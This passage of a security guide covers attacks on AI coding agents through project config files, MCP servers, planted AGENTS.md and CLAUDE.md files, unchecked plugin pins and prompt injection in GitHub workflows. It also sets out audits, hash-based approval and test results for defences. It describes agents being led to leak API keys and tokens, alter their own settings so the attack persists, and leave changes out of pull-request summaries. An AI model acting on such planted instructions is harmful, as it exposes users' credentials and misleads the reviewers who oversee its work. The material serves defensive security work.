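They then tried MCP servers. Two project settings approve the servers that the same project defines, which saves a team some set-up. With these settings on, the server's command ran before the user had answered the trust prompt, and the calculator appeared on top of the prompt. Since September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer before running the command.

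The last flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, without starting a program. A project could set the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and the tool began sending them, each carrying the key, before the user had answered the prompt. An attacker with a stolen key could also read and change files that the victim's team stored with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic changed Claude Code to send no requests until the user accepts the folder. TechRadar lists severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the MCP flaw and 5.3 for the key theft.

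All three fixes rely on the trust prompt. They give the user a better warning or a chance to refuse, but a user who accepts the folder still accepts its settings.

### Trust prompts that default to yes

In *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, the security company Adversa AI tested four command-line agents. As soon as the user trusted a project's folder, each agent started the MCP servers that the project defined. The servers ran outside any sandbox, with all of the user's privileges. "Trust" was the preselected answer in all four agents, so pressing Enter once was enough to start the servers.

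| Tool | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's prompt was the most informative, but the attacker picks the server's name and can call it "linter", so a careful user would also need to see the command. Adversa AI did not test whether people refuse more often when a prompt shows more information.

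Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. The later version that Adversa AI tested asked only whether the user had created the project or trusted it. It mentioned reading, editing and executing files "here", although an MCP server can read any file the user can, including keys and other projects.

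Adversa AI also compared this with a project setting that turns off Claude Code's requests for approval. That setting triggered a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected, even though the model would still have to decide to do something harmful. An MCP server can do harm without any decision by the model, but it got no separate warning. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Claude Code's documentation, the approval setting no longer takes effect when it comes from a project.

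Anthropic declined the TrustFall report. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, so code that runs afterwards has not crossed a boundary. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues, in what seems a fair objection, that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out. Organisations should not expect a patch for behaviour that Anthropic considers correct, and should check what the prompt shows in the version they use.

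Claude Code shows no prompt when it runs in a build pipeline, because there is no terminal to show it in. Adversa AI reports that Anthropic's official GitHub Action also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically, so a pull request could start a server by adding a single definition file. In a demonstration on Adversa AI's own repository, a server started this way sent out the pipeline's environment variables (named values that programs read when they start), including a fake secret planted for the test. How much an attacker gains depends on the credentials in the pipeline. Adversa AI advises running the agent only on branches that someone has reviewed, and blocking any pull request that changes `.mcp.json` until a person has read it. That check has to finish before the agent starts.

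A second prompt can help, but only for the settings it covers. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex prompts users to review each hook separately after they trust a project, and again if the hook's definition changes. The review does not cover the contents of a script that the hook calls, so the script can change later without triggering a new prompt. Codex started a project's MCP servers without any second review. Datadog's researchers also used a project's environment variables to make Claude Code run a program from the repository in place of Git, which Claude Code runs automatically at start-up.

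### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. It steals credentials from a developer's machine and plants itself in every repository those credentials allow it to change. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* traces the attack of 3 June 2026, in which one maintainer's five repositories received the same malicious change within 49 seconds. The change was titled to look like a routine dependency update. It touched six files, including a 4.3 MB program that led to the credential stealer and five files meant to start that program.

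SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven kinds of launcher across the campaign:

- hooks for Claude Code and for Gemini CLI, which ran at the start of a session
- a task for the editor VS Code, which ran when someone opened the folder
- a test script for npm, the JavaScript package manager
- entries in the files of Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby
- a Cursor rule that told the agent to run the program as part of project setup

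Only the Cursor rule depended on a model following instructions, so even a perfect defense against prompt injection would have left the other six working. SafeDep first wrote that opening an infected folder was enough to run the program. It later added that most of the tools ask once whether to trust a folder, and that developers click through without reading.

A search of GitHub found 123 infected repositories, including one of Microsoft's Azure projects. This is a minimum, because code search covers only default branches. It also skips large files, so the search found the small launchers but could not have found the program itself.

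SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that a second check on 11 June, six days after the company published the list, found the program still in 86 of the 123 repositories. Another 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. The maintainers of MeterSphere's `helm-chart` had cleaned its default branch on 8 June, but three other branches were still infected.

SafeDep catalogued 808 malicious changes, and all but three carried the real maintainer's name and email address, so looking for a suspicious author would not have helped. Many also had false dates that fitted the branch's history. Searching for a known file fingerprint would also have missed copies, because the attacker rebuilt the program for different victims. SafeDep recommends checking every branch for the planted files.

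Tenable found that Miasma and a related worm also search the developer's home folder for AI tool settings and add a start-up hook there. Deleting the infected project would leave that hook in place, so an audit needs to cover the home folder as well as the repository.

### An audit, step by step

An audit should list everything in a project that can start a program, whether or not it looks malicious. Datadog's inventory includes hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, development containers, environment variables, start-up files for languages such as Python, and ordinary programs stored in the repository. Miasma adds package scripts to that list. The last column of the table below lists a suggested owner for each main location, though in a small team one person may own them all.

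| Location | Where to look | When a program starts | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | `.claude/`, `.gemini/`, `.codex/` | At a set event, often the start of a session | Owner of the agent configuration |
| MCP definitions | `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | When the agent starts | Owner of the agent configuration |
| Environment variables | Agent, editor and container settings | When another program reads the variable | Owner of the agent configuration |
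| Editor tasks | `.vscode/`, workspace files | When someone opens the folder or runs the task | Maintainers of the developer tools |
| Development containers | `.devcontainer/` | When the container is created or starts | Maintainers of the developer tools |
| Package scripts | `package.json`, `composer.json`, `Gemfile` | During installation or tests | Maintainers who approve dependencies |

1. Fetch the repository without opening it in an editor or an agent. SafeDep's scan downloads the history but never writes the project's files to disk, so no tool can pick them up.
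2. Search every branch for the locations in the table. Include `.claude/settings.local.json`, which outranks the project's main settings file and which an attacker can ship as well.
3. Read each command with its arguments, and follow every file it refers to. Adversa AI warns that an MCP definition can hold an entire program in its arguments, so a scan for suspicious script files would find nothing.
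4. Remove what the project doesn't need, and name an owner for the rest. GitHub can require the owner's approval for changes to a listed file. A script that a hook calls needs the same owner as the hook.
5. Check the AI tools' settings in each developer's home folder.
6. Run the search again on every pull request, and hold back those that change a listed location until the owner has approved them.

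The search has to cover the tools people use. Datadog publishes one that looks for about twenty terms in the folders of Codex, Claude Code, VS Code and development containers. It would have listed only two of Miasma's seven launchers, the Claude Code hook and the VS Code task, because the other five are in files it doesn't search. SafeDep's general search appears to cover five, missing the Cursor rule and the npm script. SafeDep wrote it after seeing the worm, so it may do worse against a new one.

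Suppose the search finds a hook that formats code after each edit, an MCP server for a test database, and a setting that approves all of the project's MCP servers. The team keeps the hook and gives its script the same owner. The server's definition names a package without a version, so a later start may run different code. The team adds the version it has checked. Kapner and colleagues found packages named without a version in 24.5% of the 1,063 public agent set-ups that had an MCP configuration.

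The approval setting is harder to decide on. Adversa AI sees no legitimate reason to store it in a repository, but Donenfeld and Vanunu describe one: new team members get the same tools without setting them up. For most teams, that convenience is probably not worth letting the repository approve its own programs. Each developer can approve the server in their own settings, or the organisation can do so centrally.

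Datadog's researchers warn that a repository may be unsafe even if a search finds nothing. They suggest treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its set-up script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without credentials. They also recommend monitoring the programs that an agent starts from inside the project, especially before the first prompt. Legitimate tools also start programs this way, so Adversa AI proposes a narrower alert for a long-running process that matches an MCP definition in a recently cloned folder.

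If someone has already opened an infected project, clean logs are weak evidence that nothing happened, because the program runs before the agent's conversation begins. Adversa AI advises replacing every credential the machine could reach.

### Settings that a project cannot override

An organisation can also override a repository's settings. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, administrators can send managed settings to every developer's machine, and Claude Code ranks these above the project's settings and the developer's own. The `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from projects. Others restrict MCP servers to the organisation's list and ignore permission rules set outside the managed settings. Adversa AI also recommends disabling automatic approval of a project's MCP servers, and expects this to stop the TrustFall attack on machines configured this way. Codex has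 a counterpart called `requirements.toml`, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* by the security company PromptArmor.

These settings have gaps, some of which depend on how the settings reach the machine. Administrators can install them as a file or through device-management software, or enter them in a web console from which Claude Code fetches them. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes the fetched settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user can bypass them on a device that the organisation doesn't manage.

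For malicious repositories, the bigger concern is the start of a session, when a start-up hook would run. On a machine with no saved copy of the settings, Claude Code may open the session while still fetching them, and by default it continues without them if the fetch fails. An organisation can prevent Claude Code from starting without fresh settings, but then a network failure stops everyone's work.

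The fetched settings also don't reach every session. A pipeline job that uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console belongs to a separate organisation in Anthropic's system, so it doesn't receive them. Sessions that use Claude through a provider such as Amazon Bedrock don't fetch them from Anthropic either. A settings file on the machine works in both cases.

When an organisation uses both methods, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain, without a warning. An organisation that blocks project hooks in a file could lose that block by later adding an unrelated rule in the web console. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead, and the `/status` command shows which source is in force and which ones Claude Code skipped.

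Even a flawless set-up covers only Claude Code. It could have blocked one of Miasma's seven launchers, but the VS Code task and package scripts would still have run. It's also unclear whether the limits on hooks and MCP servers would stop the environment-variable route that Datadog found, so an organisation should test that separately.

Few organisations may be configuring these settings securely. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company has not often seen it done. This is one vendor's impression, not supported by a count.

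### What the surveys and tests measured

Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 public repositories with agent set-ups and found that 409 (15.4%) had an MCP package without a fixed version or approved a broad range of commands in advance. The repositories came mostly from lists and topics that advertise agent tools, so private company projects may differ. These settings are risky but are not themselves attacks, and the researchers did not measure how many problems their scanner missed.

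Their study also shows how easily two checks can share a mistake. A separate program confirmed nearly all of the scanner's findings, but both programs treated a general approval for the file-search command `find` as permission for an agent to run any other program. According to Claude Code's documentation, the approval does not allow this, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. Auditors therefore have to check each rule against the tool's current behavior, because a second scanner built on the same assumption will repeat the error.

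Codacy's *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* covers more projects but has less to do with attacks. Codacy, which sells code-checking tools, found problems in 1,604 repositories, and 354 of the 1,353 organisations had at least one. Most of the roughly 19,000 issues were about unclear wording or missing instructions for what to do after a failure. About 1,150 were about security, such as permission to run dangerous commands. Codacy did not report how many, if any, came from an attacker.

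There appears to be no published test of how many attacks an audit of repository settings catches. The closest is an experiment by Li and colleagues on hooks in plugins, which are installable add-ons. They ran three scanners on 40 malicious and 40 benign bundles, each containing a hook.

| Scanner | Malicious bundles caught, of 40 | Benign bundles flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program | 0 | 0 |
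| Semgrep, a code scanner, with five general rules | 19 | 0 |
| HookPolicy, eight rules written for hooks | 20 | 0 |
| All three together | 21 | 0 |

HookPolicy's result is compatible with a recall of about 35% to 65%. The researchers wrote the rules, the attacks and the harmless examples themselves, so real plugins could give quite different results. The false-alarm rate of zero is the least reliable figure because the harmless examples were simple and low-risk.

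These scanners tried to tell malicious hooks from benign ones. A plain search for hooks would have listed all 80 bundles, so it would have missed no attack, but a person would have had to judge every command. Nobody seems to have measured how well people make that judgment. The reviewers in Kao and colleagues' README study missed every planted step, but they were not looking for attacks. A short command in a settings file is also probably easier to question than a line of setup instructions.

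## Planted instruction files, and approving and pinning what agents load

An audit of repositories misses any instruction file that arrives after the audit or is in a folder outside those repositories. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding one in a customer's Downloads folder.

### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how Forever's software stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in Downloads, the folder where the agent was working, and not from a repository. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and its author had aimed it at Codex.

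Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, showed that a website could have planted it, but did not establish that one had. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose the file's name. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't ask about a text file, even if an agent will later act on it.

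Weizman and Samet then tested the customer's file by opening Codex in a folder containing it and asking for an unrelated task. Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The real package ran once, in an isolated virtual machine.

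The researchers had to write a different attack for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. Their CLAUDE.md file told the agent to change a setting so that its requests, which carry the user's login token, went to a server they controlled. Claude Code did so about 50% of the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code on the machine within the same session. The two products' main rates are a poor basis for comparison because they come from different files with different goals. Help Net Security also doesn't give the number of attempts behind them.

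The attack on Codex lasted beyond the session. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* describes how Codex, before installing the package, added a server to its own settings in `~/.codex/config.toml`, a file that applies to the whole computer. Every later Codex session, in any project, would then run the attacker's command, even if the user deleted the AGENTS.md file. Weizman and Samet advise anyone who finds a planted file to check the agents' settings for unfamiliar servers and addresses, and to replace the login token. They would treat any computer that installed the package as compromised.

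A scan of every repository in the company would have missed both the planted file and the altered settings. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least occasionally, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. The customers are companies, so the share of developers who do this is probably much lower. Still, an inventory should include Downloads, home folders and the folders above each project, because Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from those parent folders.

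Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But the design could change. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust covers any file that arrives later. Codex already asks users to review a hook again if its definition changes. If it had also asked about the new AGENTS.md file, this customer could have refused.

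### Files that arrive after the review

Reviewing a repository before using it can't catch an instruction file that is created later. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that the company's AI Red Team built to demonstrate this. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex's environment was building a project. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave this out of its pull request summary. Codex had no internet access during the test, but the attack didn't need it because the library was already installed.

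OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised library. This is partly right, because a malicious library can already run its own code. But the attacker also controlled what the agent's summary left out, and many reviewers start from that summary.

Attackers also plant instruction files in public repositories. In the last week of October, the software security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files, according to Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026). The attackers padded the files to about 13 MB, roughly 400 times what Codex reads by default. No legitimate instruction file needs to be that long, so even a simple size limit would flag them. Workloft does not report how JFrog found the repositories or whether anyone has cleaned them, so the malicious files may still be there.

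In another campaign, the attacker replaced a project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions. Pillar Security reports that Claude Code, which was reviewing the project's pull requests, detected and refused the instructions within 82 seconds. Blocking any altered instruction file would have stopped this attack without relying on the model to recognise it.

### Approving exact contents

Such a control can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash means the contents are the same.

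An organisation can use hashes to allow only the instruction files it has approved:

1. Start from the audit's list of files that can start a program, and add every file that instructs an agent, including skills with all their scripts and documents.
2. Read each file, then record the hash of the version that passed. Store the record where neither the agent nor a contributor can change it, or an attacker could add the hash of a malicious file.
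3. Name an owner for each file and require that person's approval for every change, as for agent configuration. Update the recorded hash only after the owner has approved the new version.
4. Compare the files with the record before each session. A small program can do this and start the agent only if every file matches and the folder holds no unlisted instruction files. A missing file should also stop the agent, since it may have contained a restriction.
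5. Keep checking while the agent works. A check at the start would miss a file that a library writes during a later build. The most reliable place is the harness, which could compare each instruction file at the moment it loads it. Where the harness can't do this, NVIDIA recommends using endpoint security tools, which monitor a machine, to protect AGENTS.md files and report unexpected changes.

This procedure would have stopped the file in Downloads if the check ran in every folder where the agent started. Nobody had approved the file, so it would not have mattered that it looked harmless.

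Suppose a team approves four files on Monday and compares them again on Friday. By then, a fifth file has appeared.

| File | What happened since Monday | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | A colleague corrected a comma | Altered |
| `CLAUDE.md` | An attacker added a line that installs an unfamiliar package | Altered |
| `docs/AGENTS.md` | Someone created it | Not approved |
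| A skill's SKILL.md | Nothing, but a web page it links to now has malicious instructions | Match |
| A Cursor rule | Nothing, but it was malicious on Monday and the reviewer missed it | Match |

The comparison flags both the corrected comma and the attacker's line, so a person has to tell them apart. It misses the last two problems because neither file has changed. The team can fix the problem in the fourth row by keeping an approved copy of the linked page in the repository and pointing the skill to that copy. Only a better review on Monday would have helped with the fifth.

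Problems like the one in the fifth row may be common. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 software components from July to October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 82%, apparently of the MCP servers Ox had flagged, were malicious in the first version Ox observed, so there was no clean version to compare them against. Sixty-seven percent, apparently also of MCP servers, ran on the publisher's own machines. A customer can record the hash of the settings that connect to such a server, but the publisher can change the server's code without changing those settings.

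### Workloft's trial

Workloft runs an unattended agent on a schedule with real credentials. In October, it added a scan of instruction files and hooks to its daily security checks. The scan hashes each file with SHA-256 and inspects only new or changed files for warning signs such as very large size, long encoded passages, commands that download and run a program, and phrases typical of prompt injections.

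Workloft tested the scan on ten malicious files that its team wrote and on the 116 real files in its 43 repositories. The scan caught all ten and also flagged three of the real files, which were Workloft's security hooks and contain commands that attackers also use. Once the hooks' hashes are on record, the scan ignores the hooks until they change.

This is a small trial by the tool's own makers. Detecting ten out of ten attacks is compatible with a true recall as low as about 72%, and three false positives out of 116 are compatible with a true false positive rate of about 1% to 7%. The more serious weakness is that the people who chose the warning signs also wrote the attacks. Workloft expects that an attack in plain language could get through.

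Workloft's scan is also more lenient than the procedure above. A new file without any warning signs raises no alarm, even though nobody has approved it. The first scan accepts existing files as good, so a malicious file already there becomes part of the record. The daily scan covers only repositories, so it would not have checked Downloads. A stricter rule would produce more alarms but would not depend on guessing what the next attack looks like.

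### Plugin4Shell, and pins that nobody checked

Plugins, like skills, can change after a team has reviewed them. Red Hat (2026) warns that if an installer neither pins a version nor checks a hash, one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning each plugin to a reviewed commit, a snapshot of the project that the version control program Git identifies by a hash.

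On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents had mishandled these pins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared intact.

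The victim did not have to click anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach an installed plugin when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports. The attacker must control the repository, but AIR's earlier research suggests this is realistic, since it found takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills in active use, affecting 134,000 agents.

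AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. The fix takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). With the fix, the agent checks which commit is on disk after fetching the plugin and stops if it differs from the pinned commit.

| Agent | Status on 18 September 2026 | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Update |
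| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | Install only plugins hosted on GitHub until a fix arrives |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Move to another agent |

GitHub and AIR disagree about how exposed Copilot users are. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its platform already blocks the misleading names the attack relies on. AIR answers that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow those names. Both claims are correct, so a company can protect Copilot users by permitting only plugins hosted on GitHub, though this excludes other hosts that Copilot officially supports. This would not protect Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

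AIR has an interest in making the problem look serious, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says that no customers of either were affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

A team could have caught the substitution without waiting for a patch by hashing the installed files itself and comparing the hashes with those of the copy it had reviewed. This check doesn't rely on the agent to report correctly what it installed. It has to run after every update and before the next session, so the team would need to turn off background updates or have them wait for the check.

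### The work of reviewing

A hash comparison flags every edit, so the number of alarms depends on how often people change their files. Suppose a company has 116 instruction files and hooks, as Workloft does, and 12 of them change each week. At ten minutes per review, the owners spend two hours a week reviewing them. That seems reasonable for a team that gives its agents real credentials. Plugins and skills take more time to review because one update can change many scripts. A pinned plugin also goes without security fixes until someone approves the new version.

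If the owners fall behind on reviews, they will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. Short instruction files help, and so does removing unused plugins. A team can also show owners only the changed lines, as long as the full file is one click away, because a new line can change the meaning of an older one.

Approval helps only if the reviewer notices malicious instructions. The reviewers in Kao and colleagues' study missed every planted setup step, so owners need to know what to look for. Both of Forever's attacks required the agent to change its own settings, and there is rarely a good reason for a project's coding guidelines to include such an instruction. Weizman and Samet also advise suspicion of any instruction to bypass approval prompts or a sandbox. The owner should also question each line that installs a package, runs a downloaded program or sends data elsewhere.

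A mistaken approval can go unnoticed for months, because an approved file isn't flagged again until somebody edits it. It's worth recording who approved each version and which sessions loaded it, so that if a file later proves malicious, the team can work out which machines and credentials it may have affected.

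## Agents in build pipelines, and limiting their permissions

Approving instruction files works best when someone is there to block a suspicious one. In a build pipeline, an agent often starts automatically, reads text a stranger has just posted, and finishes before anyone looks.

### Event, runner, token and secrets

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package or publish a project. On GitHub, maintainers describe these jobs in workflow files. Each file lists steps and the event that triggers them, such as a new issue or pull request. When the event occurs, GitHub carries out the steps on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

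Some steps need access to other systems. GitHub gives each run an access token, which lets programs on the runner read or change the repository within limits set in the workflow file. Maintainers can add secrets, such as a cloud password or a key for publishing packages. A workflow with an agent usually also needs an API key for the model. Microsoft notes that one runner may hold all of these credentials.

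An ordinary job runs the same steps regardless of an issue's text, but an agent decides what to do after reading it. If the agent can also reach a secret and post a comment, anyone with a free account can try to make it publish the secret. They don't have to wait for a developer to clone or open anything, and in a public repository they can read the workflow file first to see which tools the agent has. This set-up is more exposed than any other common one, so Microsoft recommends an "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three things: text from outsiders, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out.

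According to Isbarov and colleagues, a GitHub code search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that use Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that use OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that use Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search does not show how many of these agents read text written by outsiders.

An outsider normally proposes a change from a fork, their own copy of the project. GitHub withholds the project's secrets from workflows that run on the `pull_request` event for a fork. These secrets include the key the agent needs to reach its model, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions may switch to `pull_request_target`, which supplies the secrets. Workflows that run on new issues also get the secrets.

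### Three disclosures and the vendors' fixes

Google used an agent to sort new issues in its Gemini CLI repository. In *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025), the security company Aikido describes how the workflow put each issue's title and text directly into the prompt. The agent could edit issues and had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. Daelman tested an issue containing planted instructions on a private copy with dummy credentials, and the agent wrote the credentials into the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido, which sells a scanner for this problem, says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies.

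In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on three vendors' agents he had developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and Google's Gemini CLI Action both posted API keys in public comments. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used, and said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google accepted the report and paid a reward.

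The third agent, GitHub Copilot, had more protection. GitHub filtered secrets out of the environment that shell commands receive, scanned the agent's changes for credentials and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three measures. GitHub called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring tighter restrictions.

Guan argues that vendors should list what an agent may do instead of blocking commands one at a time, because another command can usually read the same data. Microsoft soon found a case that supports this argument in Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic product. Its shell commands ran in isolation without the secrets, but its file-reading tool was not isolated and could read the API key. On 5 May, Anthropic blocked access to the files involved.

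RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security had reported two other problems with Claude Code Action in January. According to *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), the action was supposed to start only for people with write access, but its check also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can register. Anthropic used the action in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered its code and reached every project that depends on it. Anthropic fixed the check in four days.

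The other problem was in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. It let anyone start the agent and gave the agent write access to issues, including permission to edit and delete other people's. An attacker who stole the token could have altered a maintainer's issue just before a more powerful agent read it. Anthropic now makes the agent ignore text edited after the workflow starts and removes secrets from the environment of programs the agent runs.

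On 17 February, before RyotaK published, someone exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's post-mortem on an unauthorised release of its npm package the same day.

These fixes blocked specific attack routes, but in most cases the secrets stayed on the same machine as the agent. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security broke Claude Code Action's default set-up again after each of several patches. By the last round, he could recover secrets without making an outside connection, changing the repository or leaving a trace in the logs.

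### GitInject's eleven attacks

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such attacks under real conditions. For each run, the framework creates a new public repository, installs a workflow and posts a pull request or an issue containing the attack. It waits for GitHub to finish the job, then checks the result and deletes the repository. For most attacks, a program checks GitHub for evidence, such as a token in a comment. A model judged whether an agent's review had missed a malicious change, and the researchers checked each verdict.

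One study tested eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of them, the attack worked against at least one of the models tested.

| Agent | Stole credentials | Corrupted a review | Listed private repositories | Ran up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
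| Codex Action | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini CLI Action | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Cline | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The table is a poor ranking of the vendors because the workflows had different settings. Google's example keeps the GitHub token out of the project folder, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's leave it there. The researchers had also changed the trigger in Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` so the agent would have a key. Cline's workflow responded to anyone who mentioned it in a comment, so an outsider could get a list of the owner's private repositories.

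Each combination of attack, workflow and model ran five times, and the five results always agreed. But five runs is a small sample, and an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

The live tests also showed that one attack proposed by Claude was a false alarm. The attack targeted a workflow that repairs failed tests, and it worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job. An organisation testing its own pipeline should therefore use an account with no special access.

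### Instruction files that arrive with a pull request

To review a pull request, a workflow usually copies the project onto the runner as it would look after the merge. The agent can then load a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file from the pull request as the project's own guidance before anyone has accepted it. Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with planting text in the description of a pull request or issue.

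| Model | Attacks that worked from a description | Attacks that worked from an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

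Four of 30 attacks worked from a pull request description, and 14 of 18 worked from an instruction file. The two groups contain different attacks, but matched pairs showed the same pattern. A request for the Gemini key failed in every run from the description and succeeded in every run from a GEMINI.md file. Rewording made no difference in tests with Sonnet 4.5, where all ten new versions of each of two attacks worked from the file and failed from the description.

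One attack worked without access to a shell or to secrets. The pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way, and a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons to a separate security team. Claude called the comparison appropriate and raised only minor points, but it flagged the flaw when the file was absent.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks from instruction files, so training may be helping. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both, and two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. All three models have successors that GitInject has not tested. Two of the Claude attacks also worked from instruction files outside GitHub, in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face.

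The remedy is to load instruction files and agent configuration from the branch that maintainers have accepted. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Claude Code Action has done this for `.claude/` and `.mcp.json` since version 1.0.74, which closes the route that the pipeline variant of TrustFall used. Other workflows can replace these files with the accepted versions before the agent starts. However, any fixed list of file names will become outdated. Isbarov and colleagues point out that Gemini CLI also loads commands from TOML files, which a filter for Markdown would miss.

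A safer setup starts the agent in a copy of the accepted branch and puts the pull request in a second folder for the agent to read. Because Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, the workflow should remove instruction files from the second folder too. The agent can still review changes to those files if the workflow supplies the changes as plain text.

### What the defenses stopped, and what they cost

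The researchers then tested defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to measure how much the defenses interfered with normal work.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Review tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the GitHub token out of the project folder | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
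| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown limits together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Token, tool, Markdown and author limits together | 0 | 3 |

Projects can limit the token by adding one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to the step that copies the project onto the runner. This had no drawbacks in these tests, so every project that doesn't need the stored token should add it, whether or not it uses an agent. The setting does not protect other secrets, such as the model's API key.

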